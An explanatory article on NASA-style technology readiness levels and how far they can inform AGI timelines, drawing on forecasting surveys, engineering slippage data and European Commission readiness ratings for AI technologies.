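# Technology readiness assessment of artificial general intelligence and what it says about timelines

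## Readiness levels, AGI and timelines: what the terms mean

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale that engineers use to grade the maturity of a technology. The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where a finished system has worked in real operation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, range from a few years to more than a century. Some people try to narrow this range by assessing how mature the technology is today and inferring how long it still needs. Whether a maturity grade can tell us when AGI will arrive depends on what the grade measures and what would count as arrival.

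### The nine levels

Stan Sadin of NASA headquarters devised the scale in 1974. NASA published formal definitions of seven levels in 1989 and settled on nine in the 1990s. In 1999, Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the US Defense Department took on less mature technology than private firms did. The department endorsed the scale in 2001. The European Commission recommended the scale to EU-funded projects in 2010 and began using it in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme, in 2014.

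NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and gives its exit criterion, which is the evidence a project must document before the level counts as complete.

| Level | State of the technology | Evidence NASA requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Written description covering feasibility and benefit |
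| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis or experiments that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Components working in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | Prototype working in a relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
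| 7 | Prototype working in the operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Finished system qualified by test and demonstration | Test results that verify predictions |
| 9 | Finished system proven in actual missions | Documented results from operation |

A "relevant" environment reproduces the important conditions of use, while an "operational" environment is the actual setting in which the technology will be used. In *AI Watch*, a study for the European Commission, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) assign levels 1 to 4 to the laboratory, 5 and 6 to simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 to real ones. They also point out that the scale starts with applied research. Fundamental research, which may lay the foundations of a future technology, would belong at a "TRL 0" that the official scale does not have, so a field still searching for its basic principles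 cannot be assigned a level.

The right-hand column of the table adds a requirement to the definitions. From level 3 to level 8, the technology must work, and its performance must match what its designers predicted. A technology that performs well for reasons nobody could have calculated beforehand can therefore fit the definition of a level and still lack the evidence NASA requires for it.

### How an assessment works

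A technology readiness assessment applies the scale to one particular system. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) sets out good practice for US agencies in five steps: plan the assessment and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write the report, and use the findings. Most of the difficulty is in the second and third steps. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system also needs it to meet its performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. A spacecraft needs bolts, for example, but ordinary bolts are not a critical technology because neither they nor their use is new.

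The team then grades each critical technology. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, recommends a grid with a row for every system, subsystem and component. The columns record what engineers have built, at what scale, and in what environment they tested it. The least mature part sets the level of the whole system, unless engineers have never put the parts together. In that case, the system gets a lower grade than its parts, and the assessors judge how much lower from the complexity of the integration.

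A technology's readiness level depends on where it is used. Driverless trains, an example from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, already carry passengers on some underground lines, which is level 9, but the same technology may not be ready for the general railway. Under NASA's rule, a proven system that enters a new environment or becomes part of a new design drops to level 5 until further analysis or testing justifies a higher level. Suppose the general railway also requires a sensor that detects cattle on the track, and this sensor has only worked on a laboratory bench. The sensor is at level 4, so the whole train is at level 4 there, even though the underground version is at level 9.

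Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treat this problem as one of generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks and settings a technology must handle to count as working. AGI is an extreme case because a wide range is most of what the term means.

NASA concedes that much of the grading depends on judgement. Engineers from different disciplines mean different things by a "breadboard", the rough first assembly of a design, and conditions relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another. NASA's solution is to agree on the terms before grading. For AGI, the first term to agree on is AGI itself, because nobody can list a system's critical technologies without knowing what the system has to do.

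### What would count as AGI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI, written in the context of international security, as systems that rival or surpass the human brain and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". It is hard to forecast when systems will meet OpenAI's definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

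*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that defined two milestones for respondents to date. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents dated the two milestones almost seventy years apart, even though an occupation looks like a set of tasks, so a machine that met the first definition should also meet the second, or come close.

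HLMI also has an older meaning with a much lower bar. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, used it for machines that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. This definition uses "most" where Grace and colleagues use "every", takes a typical person as the standard, and leaves out cost. The shared abbreviation causes confusion. Sarma and colleagues, for example, at one point give Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI but cite a result from the Grace survey, whose respondents had answered the stricter question.

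The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its test for AGI has several parts:

- The system is commercially available.
- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
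- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The human standard is performance in 2025, so the bar stays put if AI tools make professionals better at their jobs.

This test is easier than HLMI in some ways and harder in others. An AI service that did all desk work superbly at three times the cost of staff would pass it but fail HLMI, because it would be too expensive and couldn't do physical work. A laboratory machine that could do all human work, including physical work such as plumbing, better and more cheaply than people would meet HLMI, but it would fail the Institute's test as long as its makers kept it off the market.

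*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI by whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, rather than by jobs. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, the method adapts human tests to score AI on ten domains of ability from psychological theory, including memory and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its later GPT-5 scored 57%. Like a readiness level, such a score shows how far a system has come by the day of the test.

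### In the laboratory, in use, in society

Two forecasters who define AGI the same way can still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability is reached once any system has the ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate it. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

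HLMI and full automation of labour belong to the first stage, since both concern feasibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's test falls between the first and second stages because it requires the system to be on sale but doesn't require anyone to have bought it. "Transformative AI", another common target, belongs to the third stage. The analyst Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

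The time between the stages is uncertain. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and capable AI might help deploy itself. They cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. That is evidence of how quickly people will try a chatbot, but trying one takes much less effort than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

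Cost alone could keep the first two stages years apart. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* gives an example. Computing per dollar was then improving by about 27% a year, and AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost of running a given AI system roughly tenfold every two years. If they held, an AGI that cost $1,000 an hour at first would take six years to reach $1 an hour. The essay contrasts this with the atomic bomb, which arrived at a specific moment, 5:29 on the morning of 16 July 1945, at the Trinity test site in New Mexico.

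The readiness scale covers only part of this sequence. A machine that met the definition of HLMI but had run only in a laboratory would not be at level 9, which requires results from operation. No level corresponds to economic change.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline, properly stated, gives the probability *F*(*t*) that AGI has arrived by each year *t*. *F* never falls as *t* gets later, and it need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think AGI might never come. The median is the year in which *F* reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. Someone whose median is 2050 thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist by then, which is a much weaker claim than "AGI will arrive in 2050".

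Grace and colleagues estimated *F* from three points per respondent. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years; the other half received years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points, using a smooth curve that starts from zero and can have a long tail of late dates. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so in general it cannot match three points exactly and only approximates the answers. Because it always approaches 100% eventually, it can represent "perhaps never" only as "perhaps very late". The researchers then averaged the curves. The published range from 25% to 75% therefore describes how unsure the respondents are, taken together. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the average opinion but would not narrow that range.

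A headline date for AGI can leave out the assumptions behind it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures from spring 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Those years assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These estimates are rough because they combine medians of separate answers. The panel was also forecasting when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time before or after AGI itself appears.

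A forecast isn't wrong just because a year it mentions has passed. The median respondent in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave HLMI a 10% chance of appearing by 2022, which implies a 90% chance that it would not, and it did not. The choice of average also matters. In the same survey, the median year for even odds was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents named very distant years.

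### From a level to a date

A readiness level describes a technology's performance history, according to NASA, and contains no such probabilities. GAO states that a readiness assessment does not measure whether a project can meet its schedule. Engineers estimate time separately, and NASA's method for this is the Advancement Degree of Difficulty. It covers the work needed to raise a technology from one level to another, what that work would cost, how long it would take, and the chance that it cannot be done.

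Let *d*₃ be the time a technology needs to get from level 3 to level 4, *d*₄ the time from level 4 to level 5, and so on. A technology now at level 3 reaches level 9 after *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅ + *d*₆ + *d*₇ + *d*₈. The assessment gives the starting level but none of the durations, and the numbering doesn't imply that the steps take equal time or that every technology completes them. In a system with several critical technologies, the one with the lowest grade sets the system's level, but the one that needs the most time to reach level 9 determines when the system is ready, and these may be different technologies. The cattle sensor at level 4 might need one more year while a braking system at level 6 needs ten.

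A readiness level describes a technology's current state, but a timeline depends on how quickly the technology moves from one level to the next. Railway engineers can estimate that rate from other railways. Nobody has built an AGI, so anyone who wants to turn its level into a date has to estimate the rate from other evidence, such as the records of other technologies, the measured speed of AI progress or expert judgement.

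## What engineering programmes show about readiness levels and delay

Some engineering agency records compare how late a programme finished with how mature its technology was at the start. Others give the number of years a technology took to move from one readiness level to the next. Programmes that start with immature technology tend to overrun more, but overruns and times between levels both vary so widely that a readiness level alone can leave decades of uncertainty about a finishing date.

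### Delay after an immature start

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) covers 23 technologies, 19 from five US weapon programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology which readiness level it had reached when it entered a product's design, then compared those levels with how the products turned out. Four of the products had cost and schedule results.

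| Product | Levels of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The table is limited evidence. GAO chose the companies because they were known for developing products quickly, and the managers assigned the readiness levels afterwards, when they knew how the projects had turned out. The BAT also started with less mature technology than the Comanche but slipped about half as much. GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace contributed to its delay. Such changes accumulate in long programmes. By the Defense Department's averages, an 11-year programme goes through four programme managers and seven Secretaries of Defense.

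A comparison within the Comanche programme is more persuasive, because its technologies shared the same budget and management. The engine and rotor started at readiness level 5 and added little to the delay. The integrated avionics and the infrared sensor started at level 3, and neither had passed level 5 about ten years after the programme began.

The two products that ran on time also had long histories before their schedules began. Hughes put off its satellite until the solar cells had matured, which took more than ten years. Ford had worked on voice controls for over a decade before it included them in the Jaguar's development in 1995. Starting with mature technology makes a schedule easier to keep because the most uncertain work is done before the schedule begins. That helps a manager who has to promise a delivery date, but an estimate of when a technology will exist still has to include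 those earlier years.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, measured the relationship in 28 NASA programmes. They defined slippage as the extra time a programme took, divided by the time its managers first estimated. A five-year programme that took six years therefore slipped by 20%. Average slippage fell steadily as the starting level rose:

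| Level at start | Average slippage | Average outcome for a five-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

Individual programmes differed widely from these averages. At every level, at least one finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the worst cases, which gives slippage of about 210% at level 4. At that rate, a programme planned for five years would take more than fifteen.

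They also fitted a curve to the averages and reported that it accounted for 94% of the variation. That figure measures how well the curve fits five averages, and averaging removes the differences between programmes that matter most when forecasting a single programme. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) reports that the risk analyst Edmund Conrow repeated the calculations with a correction for the small number of data points and got 52% and 2%. In a separate regression on NASA data, Conrow found that readiness explained 26% of the variation in schedule change.

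It is believable that immature technology delays programmes, and GAO's 2020 assessment guide repeats that technologies below the recommended maturity have caused delays and raised costs. The size of the delay for any single programme is much less certain. Slippage is also a percentage of an existing engineering estimate, and nobody has an engineering schedule for AGI to correct.

### Levels give an order, not a distance

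Readiness levels are ordinal. The numbers give only an order, so a technology at level 6 isn't two-thirds of the way to level 9. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the letters A to I would work just as well.

According to the dates in *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012), GPS took 1.1 years to get from level 3 to level 4 and 3.3 years to get from level 6 to level 7. Fly-by-light, which carries a pilot's commands through optical fibre, took 7.5 years for the earlier step and 1.5 years for the later one, so no single conversion from levels to years could fit both technologies.

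Ordinal numbers also can't be averaged meaningfully, although analysts often do it. Dubos and colleagues graded each programme by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounding down, so an average of 4.62 counted as level 4. If a cheap component at level 2 delays an expensive one at level 8, the average doesn't show the problem.

Conrow tried to turn the levels into a true measure by asking experts to compare the maturity of pairs of levels. The resulting formula is 0.346 + 0.012 × *L*³, where *L* is the level. It puts level 7 at about 4.5 out of 9 and makes the step from 6 to 7 more than three times as large as the step from 3 to 4. The formula doesn't measure time, and El-Khoury and Kenley object that "maturity" mixes several things, so it is unclear what an expert means by calling one level 2.5 times as mature as another.

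Even without a common unit, each step might have a typical duration. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Kenley and El-Khoury's *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (2012), tested this on NASA data. It compared the time from level 1 to level 3 with the times from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to level 3, and found statistically significant differences. Kenley and El-Khoury later found the same in eight comparisons drawn from 582 US Army technologies, though the Army figures were planned dates rather than actual ones. But the time from level 1 to level 3 is the sum of the two shorter times, so it has to be longer than either. The test therefore shows that each step takes a measurable amount of time, but not that the steps differ from one another or that a forecaster could predict any of them closely.

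### From level 3 to a finishing date

Most of the public evidence on how long the steps take comes from one set of interviews. In 1999, Peisen and colleagues asked NASA staff how long 19 aeronautical technologies had spent at each level. Twelve had reached level 9. The table gives their times, in years, from level 3 onwards, using figures that Crépin and colleagues reproduce.

| Technology | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | Total |
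|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Movement Advisor (airport traffic) | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Runway grooves | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Flow visualisation | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Engine monitoring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Particulate imaging velocimetry | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Graphite fibre bushings | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
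| General aviation wing | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Propfan engine | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Electro-expulsive de-icing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Supercritical wing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 17.0 |
| Fly-by-light | 7.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Tiltrotor aircraft | 1 | 1 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 43.0 |

Suppose a new technology is at level 3 at the start of 2027. It would reach level 9 in spring 2029 if it moved as fast as the airport traffic system, and in 2070 if it moved as slowly as the tiltrotor. If it took the median time of about 12 years, it would reach level 9 at the end of 2038. At the pace of the middle six technologies, it would do so between 2034 and 2042.

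Adding up the median times for the six steps underestimates how long the whole process usually takes. Each median is between 1 and 1.35 years, and together they come to 6.6 years, which gives a much earlier date of August 2033, but nine of the twelve technologies took longer than that. Most of them had at least one slow step, though which step was slow varied. The supercritical wing was stuck between levels 7 and 8, for example, and fly-by-light between 3 and 4. Only a minority of technologies are slow at any given step, so they have little effect on its median, but few technologies get through all six steps without a delay. Means do add up correctly and give a total of 13.1 years, although without the tiltrotor the total would be 10.4.

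Twelve cases also can't set an upper limit on the delay. If the new technology is the same kind of case as these twelve, it has a one in thirteen chance of being the slowest of the group, and the table doesn't show how slow that would be.

El-Khoury and Kenley recommend estimating the median time for each step, with a margin of error, because a few extreme cases distort the mean in small samples. By one standard method, the 95% interval for the median of all 19 technologies runs from the fifth-shortest time to the fifteenth. For the step from level 3 to level 4, that is 0.4 to 1.5 years, although individual times ranged from 0.1 to 7.5 years. Someone forecasting the next technology needs the wider range, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the median.

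Uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks as a technology advances, if only because fewer steps remain. El-Khoury and Kenley measured it by the standard deviation, which stays above 10 years up to level 5 and falls to 5.6 years at level 6. They take this as support for GAO's advice to wait for high readiness before starting a product. But almost all of the drop comes from the tiltrotor, which took 22 years to go from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

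A technology's past speed helps a little in forecasting its later progress. Technologies that moved quickly through the early steps tended to keep doing so up to level 5, and the correlation between the time taken from level 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 was 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale). The early steps had mostly weak correlations with those after level 6, and the largest, at −0.61, was negative. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the pattern may break because a research laboratory hands the technology over to the people building an operational system. Their best forecasting method, which used each technology's past steps, reduced the typical error by 15% compared with giving every technology the same median. They warn that the method may have fitted quirks of a very small sample.

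The data are rough. Peisen's team relied on people's memories and smoothed the figures when someone couldn't recall a date. The graphite bushings, for instance, supposedly spent exactly 1.9 years on every step, which looks like a total divided equally. Crépin and colleagues looked for more evidence in records from US nuclear materials projects and found similar step times. But those projects used a different maturity scale, and the researchers tried 33 ways of converting it before settling on one, so the agreement may partly reflect that choice.

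### The technologies that never finished

A table of completion times leaves out abandoned technologies because they were never completed. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge this selection bias in the NASA data, where every technology had reached at least level 6. The totals above also exclude the seven technologies that had reached level 6 but not level 9. Slow technologies are more likely to be unfinished at the time of the interview, so leaving out unfinished ones makes development look faster than it is.

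The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. Let *G*(*t*) be the share of successful technologies that finished within *t* years, and let *p* be the chance that a technology at level 3 ever finishes. The probability that it has finished by year *t* is then

*F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*).

The table estimates *G* but not *p*, so reading it as a complete timeline assumes that *p* is 100%. If *p* were 80%, the time until completion has even odds would rise from 12 years to about 14.5. If *p* were 50%, the chance of completion within 12 years would be 25%, and it would never rise above 50%.

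For AGI, *p* would have to include both the chance that a particular approach fails and the chance that funding stops. Another approach might then succeed, but it would have its own starting level and durations, which the failed project's record wouldn't show.

### Waiting for a discovery

Completion records also start late. Programme managers start counting once they have a budget and a design, and even histories that cover all nine readiness levels start after someone has observed the basic principle.

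GPS had an unusually clear starting point. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, researchers at the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland found they could work out the satellite's whole orbit from the changing pitch of its radio signal. Their colleague Frank McClure saw that the method would also work in reverse, so a receiver on the ground could use a known orbit to find its own position. By Crépin and colleagues' dates, a complete working GPS followed 22.7 years after the basic principles were in place. Even someone who knew in 1950 how long each step would take could not have predicted the completion date, because the first step depended on an unplanned discovery.

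GAO told Congress in 2007 that "there is no way to estimate how long it would take" to build a satellite system while its critical technologies are still in the early stages of discovery and invention. Dubos and colleagues quote this statement and say their figures add nuance to it. But even the least mature programmes in their sample averaged level 4, where components already work in a laboratory. Their data can therefore show how far such programmes overrun their schedules, but cannot test GAO's claim about technologies still being invented.

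This matters for AGI because people disagree about whether its basic principles are known. If they are, engineering records offer at least a rough comparison. If a principle is still missing, a forecaster has to add the time needed to find it, which none of these records measure.

### What the scale was built to do

People who use readiness levels at work also have complaints about them. *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) identified 15 challenges, including subjective grading and poor treatment of integration. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) returned to the subject with 19 interviews in seven organisations.

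The contractor for the Comanche helicopter struggled to make several avionics modules run simultaneously within the aircraft's size and weight limits. Grading each module separately would not have revealed this integration problem. Subjective judgement affects research on readiness levels as well as their use in programmes, since both GAO's levels and Peisen's durations came from people looking back on their own projects.

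The most serious defect of readiness levels for forecasting is that they do not measure the difficulty of the remaining steps. El-Khoury and Kenley note that a technology at level 6 may still need long and costly work, while another at level 2 may be easy to finish. *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Maturity Assessment Approaches* (Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2009) likewise concludes that the scale captures only a small part of what decision-makers need, and reviews other methods that might supply the rest.

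Defenders of the scale can fairly reply that it was built to control risk in procurement, not to predict when inventions will arrive. A buyer who knows that a technology is immature can delay the product, lower its requirements or go ahead and accept the risk. The buyer can also plan for overruns. Assuming slippage follows a normal distribution, Dubos and colleagues estimate that a spacecraft programme starting at level 6 should add 43% to its schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing on time. None of these decisions requires knowing when an unproven technology will reach level 9.

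A technology can reach a high readiness level and still not be used. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much.

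## How AI technologies have been rated for readiness

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has made the most systematic attempt to place AI on the readiness scale. Its researchers gave each AI technology several readiness levels, one for each degree of generality. Their 2022 ratings for language software went out of date within a few years, while those for robots have mostly held up. A low level in 2022 was therefore a poor guide to how long a technology would stay at that level.

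### One technology, several levels

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the method and applied it to twelve technologies, including machine translation and self-driving cars. A journal article, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), presents the same approach. In the second edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues revised the ratings and added image and sound generation, large language models, warehouse robots and inspection robots. The method has four steps:

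1. Choose a technology. The researchers divided AI into seven areas, such as perception and planning, and picked examples from each.
2. Define grades of generality. Each grade includes everything in the grade below it and adds something harder. For home cleaning robots, the first grade is a single simple job such as vacuuming, the second is a single job that involves handling household objects, and the third is housework in general.
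3. Assign a readiness level to each grade from research papers and products. The researchers took the highest level any team or company had reached, not the average, because competitors copy digital technologies quickly.
4. Ask a panel of specialists to review the levels. Where the evidence was unclear or the reviewers disagreed, the researchers gave a range.

The panel was a limited check on the ratings. Ten of the sixteen specialists in the 2020 edition worked at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did Hernández-Orallo, and the panel reviewed ratings that the team had already drafted. The researchers accept that a larger group and a formal procedure for combining opinions would make the ratings more reliable.

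A readiness-versus-generality chart shows the results, with generality on the horizontal axis and readiness level on the vertical axis. Readiness usually falls as generality increases, because broader tasks are harder. Only a technology in the top right corner, both general and ready, would transform society. A robot vacuum cleaner is at level 9 but has changed little, whereas a robot that did all the housework would affect millions of jobs.

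The chart for virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa has three grades:

| Grade | What the assistant does | Level in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers set written queries on one subject | 9 |
| 2 | Answers spoken questions on many subjects | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | Converses on any subject, learns the user's habits and anticipates needs | 1 to 3 |

Robots that inspect and maintain pipes, tanks and industrial plants have four:

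| Grade | What the robot does | Level in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under a person's remote control | 9 |
| 2 | Helps the person steer or inspect | Products on sale |
| 3 | Inspects by itself | 7 |
| 4 | Inspects and repairs by itself | 3 |

### Flat lines and steep ones

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated the shape of a technology's line as a clue to its future progress. A steep drop between two grades suggests that the wider task needs new fundamental research, which is usually slow. A flatter line suggests that the basic ideas already exist and that the remaining obstacles may be safety, ease of use or public expectations. They therefore considered flat lines more promising, and found them for language models, self-driving cars and warehouse robots. The steep group included home cleaning robots and expert systems, which reason from stored knowledge.

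They also point out that the shape of the line depends on how the assessor chooses the grades, which weakens this argument. The line for virtual assistants falls from levels 7–9 to 1–3 in one step. If the assessor added a grade for assistants that can discuss any subject but do not anticipate needs, that drop might split into two smaller ones, even though the assistants themselves had not changed. Grades of generality, like readiness levels, are only a ranking, so the steepness of the line has no fixed meaning.

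A flat line can also be a bad sign if no grade has reached level 9, because there may be no customers and no industry to pay for further research. Robot vacuum cleaners helped their field by giving it a modest first product that people would buy.

### The language ratings

In the 2022 edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave language models a high level for ordinary language tasks, 3 to 5 for tasks that also involve images or sound, and 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense. They put rough machine translation at level 9, high-quality translation within a restricted subject at 1 to 3, and high-quality translation of any text at level 1. They called the last of these a utopia in the short or medium term.

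OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. As of late 2026, language models can discuss almost any subject and translate most kinds of text fluently. They also work as agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and a publisher might reasonably want a human translator for a novel. But these systems are in everyday use, so levels 1 to 3 no longer describe them.

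The levels were defensible in early 2022, but open-ended conversation then advanced faster than earlier virtual assistants had. In Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' history of those assistants, answering spoken questions on many subjects took about twenty years to go from research in the 1990s to a product in the 2010s. At that pace, open-ended conversation would have arrived around 2040. The researchers did not make that projection, and they suggested that heavy investment might raise the level for conversation rapidly, which it did.

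Several other steep lines rose at the same time. The 2022 edition rated expert systems with broad knowledge and common sense at level 1. It rated programs that learn a task in any field from a few demonstrations at level 2, with no breakthrough expected soon. Language models have since supplied much of the missing ability in both cases, as they did for translation and virtual assistants. The charts showed these four technologies as separate, with separate research problems, though a single advance could help all of them. A steep line may correctly show that something fundamental is missing, but not how soon someone will find it or how many other technologies it will help.

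### The robot ratings

Home cleaning robots also had a steep line, and the warning was more accurate for them. The 2022 ratings were 9 for single simple jobs, 3 for jobs that involve handling objects, and 1 for general housework. In 2025 Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with an arm that can lift socks and other light objects off the floor. This is progress on a small part of the jobs that involve handling objects, but a robot that reliably does the housework is still not an established product.

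Inspection robots have reached higher readiness levels on narrow tasks. Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot that patrols industrial sites and collects readings by itself, so autonomous inspection has gone beyond the prototype stage of level 7. Autonomous repair is harder because the robot has to grip and move things in places that are only partly known. The researchers rated it at level 3 in 2022 because even opening a valve or cutting a pipe was still under development.

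The assessment of drones rated aerial inspection at readiness level 9, simple maintenance at level 7, and maintenance that needs dexterous handling at level 2 or 3. It forecast that simple maintenance would reach level 9 in three to five years, between 2025 and 2027.

That forecast has held for the easiest jobs. Flyability sells a drone that presses an ultrasonic probe against metal to measure its thickness, and Lucid Bots sells drones that wash buildings. The evidence is weaker for harder jobs, such as removing ice from wind turbines. The level 7 rating was based partly on a prototype drone that Aerones made for that job, but the company now services turbine blades with robots hoisted on cables. Customers may therefore get ice removed from their turbines without the drone ever reaching level 9.

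Three to five years was a reasonable guess for the last two steps, from readiness level 7 to level 9. Of the twelve NASA technologies whose times Crépin and colleagues reproduce, seven took five years or less, and the other five took between six and thirteen years.

### Self-driving cars: from prototype to service

For self-driving cars, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the six grades of the engineering body SAE International.

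| Grade | Who drives | Level in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, with some automatic help from grade 1 | 9 |
| 3 | The car, in set conditions, with a person ready to take over | 5 to 9, on average 7 |
| 4 | The car, in set conditions, with nobody ready to take over | 4 to 7, most often 5 |
| 5 | The car, wherever a typical driver could drive | 2 to 4 |

The researchers rated grade 4 too low at the time. They wrote that no commercial system of this grade existed because no country had the necessary laws. But they also reported that Waymo, Google's sister company, had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020. The service was small and the setting was favourable, but it was open to the public. The researchers' own rule was to rate the best performer, so the range for grade 4 should have reached level 8 or 9. Waymo has since expanded to other cities,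 including San Francisco and Los Angeles. This expansion would have surprised a forecaster who started from level 5, mainly because the starting level was wrong.

That service still took a long time to develop. In 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. The cars were roughly level 7 prototypes, since they were using real roads, but it took another ten years to offer the public rides without that person. Automated valet parking also developed slowly. Engineers had it working in realistic test conditions more than a decade before the 2022 edition, but did not demonstrate it in actual use until 2017.

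One reason is that rare failures take a long time to measure. Suppose a car causes fatal crashes at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Using fatal crashes alone, a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its car does at least as well. That is more than two thousand times the distance Google's cars had covered by 2010. Companies can use simulation and less serious crashes as further evidence, but a year of good driving by a prototype still shows very little about its safety.

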